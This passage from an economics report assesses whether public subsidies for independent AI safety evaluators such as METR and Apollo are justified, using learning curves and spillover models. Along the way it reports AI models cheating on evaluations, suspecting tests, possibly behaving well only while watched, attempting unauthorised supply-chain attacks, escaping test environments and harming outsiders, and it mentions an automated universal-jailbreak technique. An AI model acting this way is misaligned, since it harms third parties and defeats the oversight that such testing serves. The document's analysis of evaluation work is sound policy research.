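| Developer and consultancy | Anthropic and Accenture's evaluation capacity | at least $2bn expected over five years | September 2026 |
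| Business and other customers | UK assurance market | £1.01bn of value added | 2024 |
| Government | UK innovation fund | £11m | applications from spring 2026 |

### A handful of frontier customers

An outside evaluator of frontier models has very few possible customers. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, lists seven system cards (the reports developers publish alongside new models) that include Apollo's evaluations, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Apollo has other customers, including Google DeepMind, but losing OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt it.

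Once mature, the invented firm from the tests above sells 20 evaluations a year at $0.7m each, for an income of $14m and a profit of $4m. Suppose five developers each buy four evaluations. If one leaves and the firm keeps its staff, income falls to $11.2m and profit to $1.2m. If a second leaves, the firm loses $1.6m a year. A mature firm can therefore need help again because two customers left, even if its work is as good as before. A sensible lender would charge a higher interest rate to cover that risk, and the higher rate could look like a failure of the capital market when it is a fair price.

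Having few customers also weakens an evaluator's position when it negotiates a contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give access to non-public information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

Apollo's latest work is an example. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Apollo insisted on the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and has since used it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which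 might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. More funding would not have fixed this, because a larger team would have faced the same restrictions.

An evaluator with enough public money to pay its staff can refuse OpenAI's conditions, because it doesn't need OpenAI's fee. But if it refuses, it doesn't get to test the models. METR took no fee and was still subject to Anthropic's redactions.

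### The established rivals

Independent evaluators compete mainly with developers' own testing teams, which have access to a model throughout its training and can offer higher pay than a charity. A White House official told Curi for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that the companies have the most expertise in AI. The UK roadmap describes outside assurance as a service for firms that lack the skills in house. That description fits a hospital or a bank but not OpenAI, which has those skills.

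An outside evaluator has to be more credible than OpenAI's in-house team to sell to the company, and some of the most experienced evaluators have trouble with that. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives share Bak-Coleman's worry that the existing safety groups are too close to the top AI companies. METR took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Money can't do much to settle this kind of dispute, and a subsidy from a government that developers also lobby might make it worse.

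Consultancies compete for the same work. Accenture is the largest example so far, and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients. Their advantages are long client lists and income from other work, which a newcomer can't gain through practice alone. A consultancy of that size can survive losing a frontier developer as a customer. It may therefore look more independent than a specialist with five customers if financial dependence is the only test, even if its other dealings with the developer suggest it is less independent.

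State institutes are harder to classify, because the UK AI Security Institute competes with METR in testing models and also helps to fund it.

Outside evaluation firms may soon face another competitor. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Such a body could take much of the frontier work away from outside firms if it hired its own testers, or it might become their biggest customer if it bought evaluations from them. A government that starts a five-year subsidy now would have to guess which will happen.

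### Where money is actually short

These organisations need many of the same skills, and a good tester could move from one to another. But they sell different things to different people, so it is hard to treat them as one industry when asking which of them lack money.

Commercial security testing doesn't appear to lack private money. The customer gets the benefit and pays for it, and the field has attracted investors. Business assurance, which covers the audits and certificates that ordinary companies buy for the AI they use, has trouble with quality and skills. Some small assurance firms may struggle to borrow, but the British evidence doesn't show a general shortage of capital. Much of a subsidy open to every "AI evaluation" company would go to these two groups, because they contain most of the companies.

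Public-interest testing with published results has the best claim to subsidy, because its findings go free to people who would never buy them, and the customers most able to pay are the companies being tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select, and it proposes a central body to fund and accredit evaluators. "Entirely" is slightly overstated, since donors pay for METR's assessments, though METR still needs developers to give it access.

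The size of this shortage is uncertain. METR has described fundraising as only a partial limit, and donors have given tens of millions of dollars and may soon have far more to give. A public grant might also displace some of their money, and the field would then gain less than taxpayers spent. But the field clearly lacks a large, steady source of funds that neither the developers nor their shareholders control.

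The infant-industry argument is weakened because the part of the field that most needs such a source is also the least likely to outgrow it. Whether Alice passes Mill's test depends on whether its fees cover its costs. METR, however, gives its findings away and refuses the developers' money. Practice could make its assessments cheaper and better, but as long as it keeps to that policy, it will have no paying customers to replace its donors.

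## Whether evaluators get better and cheaper with practice

Temporary support for a young industry pays for practice, so it is wasted if practice doesn't improve the work. Evaluation firms build up tools, contacts and skill with practice, but some of what they learned on the last model doesn't help with the next.

### The learning curve

Economists usually describe learning by doing with a learning curve, on which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share every time total output to date doubles. The formula is

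c(n) = c(m) × (n/m)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − s)

Here c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, c(m) is the known cost of an earlier unit, m, and s is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If s is 20%, b is about 0.32.

Suppose the firm in the base example follows this curve with s at 20%, and its 20th evaluation, at the end of year 1, costs $1.0m. The 40th then costs $0.8m, the 80th $0.64m and the 160th $0.51m. At 20 evaluations a year, the firm reaches its 160th at the end of year 8. In the base example, the cost fell slightly faster, to $0.5m by year 6, which would require a saving of about 24% per doubling.

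Most of the saving comes early, because the first doubling of experience takes one year, the second two and the third four. This suits a government that wants to end the subsidy soon.

### What Lockheed forgot

The curve assumes that a firm keeps everything it learns. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) tested this on Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, each plane took more labour again, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its stock of experience every month, or 39% a year, a loss economists call organisational forgetting. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to another.

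Forgetting puts a ceiling on a firm's experience. Let E be the firm's stock of experience, counted in evaluations, δ the share it keeps from one year to the next, and q the number of evaluations it does each year. Then

Eₜ = δ Eₜ₋₁ + q

With Lockheed's δ of 0.61 and 20 evaluations a year, E would level off at about 51, where the firm forgets as much each year as it learns. On the 20% curve, its cost per evaluation would level off at about $0.74m. Customers pay only $0.7m, so the firm would never break even, and it would fail the Mill test even if AI models stopped changing. At 40 evaluations a year, E would level off at about 103 and the cost at about $0.59m, which is below the price.

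Steady work is therefore important. An evaluator that developers hire for a few weeks before each release and then leave idle is in a position similar to Lockheed's. In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues modelled competition between firms that both learn and forget. They found that forgetting does more than cancel out learning, and that together the two can lead firms to price aggressively. An evaluator that needs its next job to stay in practice might make concessions on its right to publish as well as on price.

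Evaluation firms may lose knowledge more slowly than Lockheed did. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes how economists compared production costs before and after strikes for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places, so the organisation kept its knowledge even if individual workers lost some of theirs. By this reasoning, an evaluation firm could lose many of its junior staff without much harm as long as its senior staff stayed. Unfortunately, senior staff are presumably the people frontier developers most want to hire.

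### What an evaluation firm keeps

The most durable asset is probably the test harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, runs it and records what it does. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. Software like this needs upkeep, but evaluators can reuse it on next year's models. They can also reuse a secure room for confidential material.

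Evaluators can also reuse report formats. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for November records that METR staff helped to write two standards. STREAM covers what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological risks, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluators. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in summer 2025, METR also drew up an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer, and a second checklist should take much less time to write.

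In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation. METR says the breadth and depth of its access let it reach this conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed. This is decent evidence that METR's work improved, but weaker evidence of learning by doing, because its staff had more access as well as more practice.

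METR now thinks that periodically reassessing a whole company is more promising than assessing each model on its release, at least for the risk that models pursue aims of their own. This might also keep METR's knowledge useful for longer, because questions about how a company monitors its agents and whether it could shut them down will still apply when the model changes.

### How METR's tests wore out

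Test questions lose their value when they leak onto the internet, where later models may pick up the answers in training. Even secret questions lose their value once models become good enough to solve them.

The second problem affected METR's software tasks within about seven months. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In August 2025 GPT-5 set a record of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By November frontier models could complete many of the original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

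*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the new figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the benchmark was "nearly saturated". Few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models, so METR could no longer use it to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

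METR has since built harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended.

The newer tests, which use longer tasks, are more expensive to make. METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it. In a separate study of programming work, reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed that a skilled person costs $150 an hour. At that rate, timing one person costs $300 for a two-hour task and $30,000 for a 200-hour task. Cotra says that METR more often estimates the human time for its long tasks than measures it, so the newer tests can also be less exact.

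METR's method has lasted much better than its tasks. METR still measures a task's difficulty by how many hours it takes a human, and did not have to reinvent that measure in 2026. But even a sound result soon needs review, because, as Kalkar and colleagues argue, evaluators must recheck a finding whenever the developer updates the model.

### What a test run costs

Researchers have begun to publish what they pay to run a benchmark once on one model. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on construction finance, reports that a run costs about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Opus 4.8. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, and a cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks.

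Longer tasks are more expensive because the model takes more steps. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes saving money by predicting early on whether an agent will succeed, compared three models. The most expensive cost more than $2,200 for one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events for agents to forecast, ran its most expensive models on subscriptions of about $220 a month. Paying by the amount of text might have cost ten times as much, according to the paper.

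These figures are mostly fees for the use of models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, explicitly excludes computing infrastructure and analysts' review time from its costs. For an outside evaluator, staff time is probably the larger expense. METR's study at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $165,000, about a thousand times the cost of a $163 benchmark run. Cheaper test runs would hardly change the cost of such a study.

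None of these publications tracks the cost of one kind of evaluation from year to year. They give prices for different tests at different dates, and METR's eleven weeks are a single observation. To find out whether evaluators' costs fall with experience, a government would need firms to report their hours and costs for comparable jobs over several years.

Such a series would also be hard to interpret, because the price of using models changes for reasons unrelated to practice. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, cost $516 to run on GPT-4o and $3,272 on Claude Fable 5, a much newer and stronger model. It cost only $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which easily outscored GPT-4o. So a given level of ability has become much cheaper, but this doesn't help an evaluator that has to test Fable 5 itself.

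### AI as assistant and as subject

AI already does some of the evaluators' work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, used Claude Opus 4.8 to help build its 144 test cases. The fees came to $1,611, or about $11 a case, excluding salaries.

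METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much time a better assistant can save. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up would probably be smaller for METR's study at Anthropic, which relied heavily on interviews and judgement, whereas a computer can time a script. A 1.8-times speed-up across that whole study would cut it from 27.5 person-weeks to about 15.

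Designing a good evaluation is harder to automate. In METR's November tests, models proposed new evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. This limit could easily disappear before a subsidy that starts now ends.

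None of this is learning by doing, because an evaluator with no experience can buy the same assistant. Cheaper labour would still help a firm pass the Mill test, but a government could not credit the saving to the practice it had paid for.

Stronger models also make more work for evaluators. They can do longer tasks, so the tests take longer, and they sometimes cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it found at least 16% were illegitimate. A person or another AI system therefore has to check long records of what the model did before anyone can trust the score. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

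The job has also grown. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while the developer is still using it internally. An evaluator who accepts this must examine the developer's controls and procedures as well as the model, over a longer period. AI may halve the time each task takes, but the total work would stay the same if the number of tasks doubled.

### When each new model cancels a year's savings

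In the base example, practice cuts the firm's cost per evaluation by $0.1m each year. If each year's new models also add $0.1m of work per evaluation, the cost stays at $1.0m and the firm loses $0.3m on each of its 20 evaluations a year, or $6m annually. It then fails the Mill test, although its staff learn just as much as before. Over ten years the losses are worth $46m today at 5% interest, compared with $11.1m in the base example, and no later gains offset them.

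If new models cancelled only half of the saving, the cost would fall by $0.05m a year and the firm would break even in year 7, so it would pass the Mill test. It would fail the Bastable test, because by year 10 its losses would be worth $18.5m and its gains only $3.8m.

Different evaluators probably fit different versions of the example. An auditor that checks companies against a written standard should be able to keep using most of what it learns, because the standard changes more slowly than the models. METR seems closer to the version in which costs stay constant. It has better tools and assistants than it had in 2025, but it has had to replace its tasks and take on much larger studies. This is only a guess without a record of METR's costs, and METR may be choosing more ambitious work because the old work has become easy.

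### Better work at the same cost

If a firm's evaluations still cost $1.0m each after six years but have become far more informative, the firm has improved in a way that the cost figures don't show. Whether it has matured as an infant industry should depends partly on who pays for the improvement. Suppose customers will pay $0.1m more each year for the better work, from $0.7m in year 1 to $1.2m in year 6. The firm then breaks even in year 4 and makes $4m a year from year 6, exactly as in the base example. It passes the Mill test, because the rising price has the same effect on its accounts as a falling cost.

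But customers may not pay more, because a developer doesn't necessarily want a more thorough evaluation, particularly one that could delay a release. If the public gets the extra benefit and the price stays at $0.7m, the firm still loses $6m a year. The work could well be worth that to society, but that would be a case for permanent funding.

Evaluators' improvement also has to be measured against current models. METR's newest tasks are much harder than those of 2025 because the old ones could no longer distinguish between the best models. If a firm found six in ten of the serious flaws in last year's models and finds six in ten in this year's, it has done well to keep up, but it hasn't improved its service. One way to check would be to plant known flaws in a system and count how many the firm finds.

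The four levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues are another way to measure an evaluator's progress. They stay fixed as models improve because they depend on how much the auditor has to take on the developer's word. A firm that moved from the lowest level to the third while its cost stayed at $1.0m would have become much better at its job. But unless its customers paid more for the result, it would still need $6m a year from other sources to keep going.

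## Which benefits of safety testing go to people who do not pay for it

Suppose an evaluation firm tests a new model for its developer and finds a way to make the model give weapon-making instructions despite its safeguards. The developer pays for the test and fixes the flaw, but other people gain too. A rival firm may read how the test worked and copy it, which is a knowledge spillover. People the weapon could have harmed are safer, which is a safety spillover. And if the firm publishes its findings, hospitals choosing a model, insurers setting premiums and officials drafting rules can use them for free, which is an information spillover.

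Of these benefits, only knowledge spillovers count towards a case for temporary support, because only they meet Kemp's condition that one firm's learning must benefit others. Safety and information spillovers come from the test itself, so even a firm that has learned nothing for ten years can provide them.

### A subsidy that is worth paying every year

The firm in the base example does 20 evaluations a year, and customers pay $0.7m for each. Suppose each evaluation costs the firm $1.0m, and that this cost never falls with practice. Suppose also that outsiders gain $0.4m from each evaluation, either from safer models or from using the findings. Each evaluation is then worth $1.1m in total, which is $0.1m more than it costs, so society gains $2m a year.

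The firm loses $0.3m on each evaluation, so it can't operate without help. If the government covers the loss, it spends $6m a year and outsiders gain $8m a year. Over ten years at 5% interest, the net gain is worth about $15m today, nearly four times the net gain in the version where the firm learns and becomes profitable. But this firm never becomes profitable, so if the government stops paying in year 11, the testing stops too.

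These benefits can also distort the Bastable test. If the value of the firm's output includes the outsiders' $0.4m, the firm has no loss-making years and passes easily, even though it fails the Mill test. An official who saw only the Bastable result might approve temporary support for a firm that will always need it.

Even a mature industry may leave some worthwhile tests undone. Once the cost of a test has fallen to $0.5m, customers who pay $0.7m cover it themselves, and outsiders get their $0.4m benefit without any subsidy. But customers might pay only $0.2m for some other tests. Including the benefit to outsiders, each of these is worth $0.6m, so it is worth running, but nobody will run it unless someone adds $0.3m.

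If a firm's tests prevent more harm as it gains experience, and rival firms copy the improvements, that knowledge spillover could justify a grant for a few years. After that, only the continuing safety benefit would justify covering the firm's losses.

### How much chipmakers learned from one another

Economists can't watch knowledge move between firms, so they check whether a firm's costs fall when its rivals produce more. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, did this for DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. Chipmakers improve greatly with practice, and the share of faulty chips can fall from as much as 90% early in a product's life to under 10% later on.

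They had quarterly figures on prices and on the shipments of 32 firms, covering seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no figures on costs, so they worked these out from a standard model of competition, in which firms with a larger market share keep a larger margin:

marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings from the practice gained by making it. The elasticity of demand is 1.8, meaning that sales fall by 1.8% when the price rises by 1%. A firm with 18% of the market would therefore have a marginal cost equal to 90% of the price.

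Irwin and Klenow then assumed that costs depend on experience, which they defined as

E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad

All outputs are totals to date. Firms learn only from their own work if α and γ are zero, and as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own if both are one. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned over three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so in total firms learned more from others' output than from their own. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled.

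Suppose the same pattern held for five evaluation firms that each do 20 evaluations a year, and each evaluation by a rival gave a firm 0.3 times as much experience as one of its own. After a year, each firm would have experience equivalent to 44 evaluations, with 24 of those coming from its rivals' work. If the cost would be $1.0m for a firm that had learned only from its own 20, the extra experience would reduce it to about $0.78m.

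Each evaluation would also give the four rivals a combined 1.2 units of experience, compared with one unit for the firm that did it, so about 55% of the learning would go to others. In the base example, a subsidy changes the pioneer's decision only if others get more than 27% of the gains. If gains are proportional to experience, the subsidy would change the decision here. With only one rival, the share going to others would be 23%, and the pioneer would go ahead without help. The number of capable rivals therefore matters as much as how easily each can copy.

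Irwin and Klenow were wary of drawing policy conclusions. Their estimates can't separate knowledge that leaks out from knowledge that firms exchange through joint ventures, hiring or deals between engineers, and firms may already be paying for some of what they exchange. Some of the estimates are also fragile. When they allowed costs to fall over time for reasons other than learning, the learning rate for one generation of chips dropped from 18% to about 1%. A similar correction could matter for AI evaluators, whose costs may fall because their software assistants improve every few months.

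Experience with one generation of chips also helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived, since each generation lasted only three to five years. An AI model usually has a much shorter life.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI evaluation. Making one would require firms to release years of cost records. The available evidence is only about whether evaluators copy one another at all.

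### Tools, methods and people that move between evaluators

Other evaluators clearly do copy software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing toolkit, Inspect, in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. Inspect runs models through multi-step tests, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026), the institute reported that more than 240 people had contributed to the code. A companion collection contains over 200 ready-made evaluations, and its maintainers, Inspect Evals, say its users include METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

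Apollo Research had spent about a year on its own toolkit but gave it up after a three-month trial of AISI's Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the company said it expected Inspect to supply features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes, the closed environments in which evaluators run AI agents. METR also chose Inspect, and in the documentation for *Vivaria*, its older tool, it recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has also built on AISI's work and shared the result as *Hawk*, which runs Inspect evaluations.

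Apollo Research expected to spend weeks moving its existing tests to the new toolkit, and it lost some control over the design. Its old toolkit was also more efficient for its particular needs. The company still judged that the switch would be worthwhile, especially if others switched too, and it planned to contribute improvements.

The sharing of Inspect is good evidence that evaluators can use each other's knowledge, but weaker evidence for subsidising firms. A state institute paid for Inspect, so no private developer lost money when others copied it. METR and Apollo use it every day, so they had their own reasons to help improve it. Firms that gain enough from sharing may do so without a subsidy.

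Some avoidable waste probably remains. AISI says that much of the supporting infrastructure is rarely documented and that every serious team builds it from scratch. Its playbook describes how to isolate untrusted code, control the cost of using models and rent enough computing power. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA reported that commenters had proposed a central board for a similar reason, so that different bodies wouldn't each pay to develop their own audit standards.

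Methods also spread. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided, much as METR does for software tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework for judging evaluators' independence partly on the AEF-1 standard, which METR staff helped to write. These examples don't show how much money anyone saved as a result.

There is less evidence about staff. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and led its development at the UK institute, later founded Meridian Labs. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to enable transfers of expert staff. But an employer that pays new staff more for what they know does not get that knowledge for free.

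Rules that protect auditors' independence may slow this down. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period before auditors can work for developers, or developers' staff can work for audit firms. This makes auditors less likely to go easy on a future employer, but it also delays the spread of what people learned inside a developer.

Evaluators can also learn from a flaw in one model what to look for in another. During one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which is an attack on a target through software it gets from someone else. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A rival evaluator that reads this can add a check for cheating to its own tests, which is a knowledge spillover.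 If OpenAI corrects GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, the people who would have suffered the attacks receive a safety spillover.

### What developers and evaluators keep to themselves

Rival evaluators can copy a testing method only if they can see it, and developers often limit what evaluators may publish. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, for example, include "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, such a period gives a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn of it. A short delay does rival evaluators little harm, but a long one could leave them with a method for testing a model that nobody uses any more.

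One of the OpenAI pilots could produce unusually useful knowledge. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly). Transluce intends to inform both the company and the public. If it can explain publicly why a test missed something, every evaluator that uses a similar test can fix its own, whereas a private memo would help only OpenAI.

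More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. They also want developers to let evaluators reveal where they disagree with one another. Publishing these disagreements could help newcomers see where the methods are weakest.

But an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer, because leaked questions lose their value (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). A subsidy that required firms to publish everything would therefore make their tests less useful. Firms can publish their scoring rules, software and sampling methods while keeping current questions private.

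The same barriers limit information spillovers. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. An insurer trying to price that risk had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

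Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. An insurer may need only a reliable conclusion, but a rival evaluator needs to know how the auditor reached it. Redactions can therefore remove most of the knowledge spillover to rivals while leaving much of the information that insurers need.

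Even a full report has limited uses. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the setting and purpose that the evaluator examined. A model that passed a test as an email assistant may still screen job applicants poorly. A hospital can't assume that a report on the general model covers the way the hospital uses it.

### When testing harms other people

Safety testing can also harm outsiders, because a favourable report can lead people to trust a dangerous system. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might recognise a test, behave well during it and act differently afterwards. Even an honest report can mislead people once it is out of date.

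A small share of misleading reports can cancel the subsidy's net benefit. In the example with a constant cost, the subsidy is worthwhile only if outsiders gain at least $0.3m per evaluation on average. Suppose a sound report is worth $0.4m to them and a misleading one does $1.6m of harm. If one report in 20 is misleading, the average gain is exactly $0.3m. If two in 20 are, it falls to $0.2m, and the government is paying for tests that cost more than they are worth. Nobody knows the real figures, but a subsidy paid per test, regardless of quality, could easily do net harm.

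Published methods may also help attackers. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get past even the strongest safeguards across many requests. Developers need to know about the technique to defend their systems, but it would also be useful to anyone who wanted to attack them. Leaving out details may not offer much protection. AISI has studied whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and if they can, they might also rebuild an attack from a summary.

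Evaluators' work can also make models more capable. Evaluators often give a model scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, to find out the most it can do. AISI offered a bounty for new scaffolding in 2024. It has also found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power. Developers can use the same discoveries to improve their products. The largest developers probably know most of these techniques already, so their smaller competitors may benefit more.

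Safety tests sometimes harm outsiders. AISI disclosed in an incident report that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations that had no part in the evaluation. Any estimate of how much testing benefits outsiders should account for such harm, and inexperienced firms may cause more of it. This is a reason to train new evaluators on less dangerous work first and to share secure testing software early.

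### Two firms of equal skill

Two evaluation firms might find the same flaws in the same number of tests, but one publishes its methods and the other reports only to its client. If their clients fix the same flaws, the two firms make the public equally safe. Neither firm publishes its findings, so insurers learn little about any particular model from either.

| Who benefits | Open firm | Private firm |
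|---|---|---|
| Rival evaluators | can copy its methods | learn little unless its staff leave |
| People exposed to the models | safer if the client fixes the flaws | safer if the client fixes the flaws |
| Buyers, insurers and governments | learn little about a particular model | learn nothing directly |

When an evaluation firm publishes its methods and tools, its rivals benefit without paying. Suppose an open firm spends $1.0m per evaluation, including $0.1m on writing up methods and preparing tools for others, while a firm that keeps its work private spends $0.9m. At 20 evaluations a year, the open firm spends an extra $2m. If its publications save four rivals $0.05m on each of their 20 evaluations, the rivals save $4m in total. That is a net gain to society of $2m, but the open firm receives none of the savings.

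A flat subsidy of $0.3m per evaluation would make matters worse. With customers paying $0.7m, the open firm would break even and the private firm would make $2m a year. The private firm could use that money to cut its prices or hire away the open firm's best people, in which case taxpayers would be helping to drive out the firm whose learning benefits the rest of the industry.

The government could instead pay either firm $0.2m per evaluation and add $0.1m for methods that other evaluators use. Both firms would then break even. The infant-industry argument supports only the extra $0.1m, which can end when rivals have little left to learn from the open firm. The $0.2m is justified if outsiders gain at least that much from the test, and it should continue as long as they gain that much.

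Real firms rarely fit either description. Alice keeps client work confidential, like the private firm, while METR publishes methods and tools but had to accept redactions at Anthropic. A grant programme would therefore do better to judge each piece of work by what others can reuse. A firm could then receive the extra payment for releasing a scoring tool but not for a confidential test done in the same month.

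The industry may also lose some customers when evaluation firms publish their methods. A developer's own testing team can copy these methods as easily as a rival evaluator can, and may then see less need for outsiders. This is fine for safety if the team uses the methods honestly, but it makes it harder for the firms that published them to become self-supporting.

### Why one country should pay

Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. A country that subsidised its chipmakers was therefore partly paying for a benefit to the whole world. Subsidising AI evaluation firms would likewise help foreign evaluators learn. People abroad would also share the safety benefits, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries.

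Suppose four countries share equally in the $0.4m that outsiders gain from each evaluation in the constant-cost example. If one country pays the whole $0.3m subsidy for each evaluation, it gets back only $0.1m, so it loses $4m a year over 20 evaluations. If all four split the subsidy equally, each pays $0.075m per evaluation and gains $0.5m a year overall. But each would gain more by letting the other three pay, so they may find it hard to agree. A country that received more than three-quarters of the benefit could sensibly pay alone. The United States might be in that position for some tests, but a small country almost certainly isn't.

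A government might also gain by letting others train the first evaluators and copying their methods a few years later. *Industrial Policy in Chips* (Goldberg, 2025), a set of slides on semiconductor policy, compares wafer prices in Taiwan and China and concludes that a later entrant can start at a low price where learning crosses borders. While it waited, however, the government would have fewer people able to test the models its citizens already use.

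A foreign government might also find less to copy than it expected. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) argue in *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* that learning crosses borders because firms choose to share it, and that firms can also shut out particular countries. The paper traces much of this sharing to chip factories' dealings with their clients and suppliers. Access to models plays a similar role in AI evaluation. A foreign government could copy METR's software, but it would still lack METR's permission to work inside Anthropic.

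Kenya's AI Safety Institute shows the limits of free tools. In a 2025 international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the UK, its researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any models. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises. They found that organisations that designed tests without controlling the necessary computing power, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

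A country may have good reason to pay for its own computers and staff even if it gets the testing software free, because it can then repeat a foreign result or investigate a problem that matters mainly at home. For example, most of the people protected by tests in Kiswahili live in East Africa, so a developer in California has less reason to pay for them.

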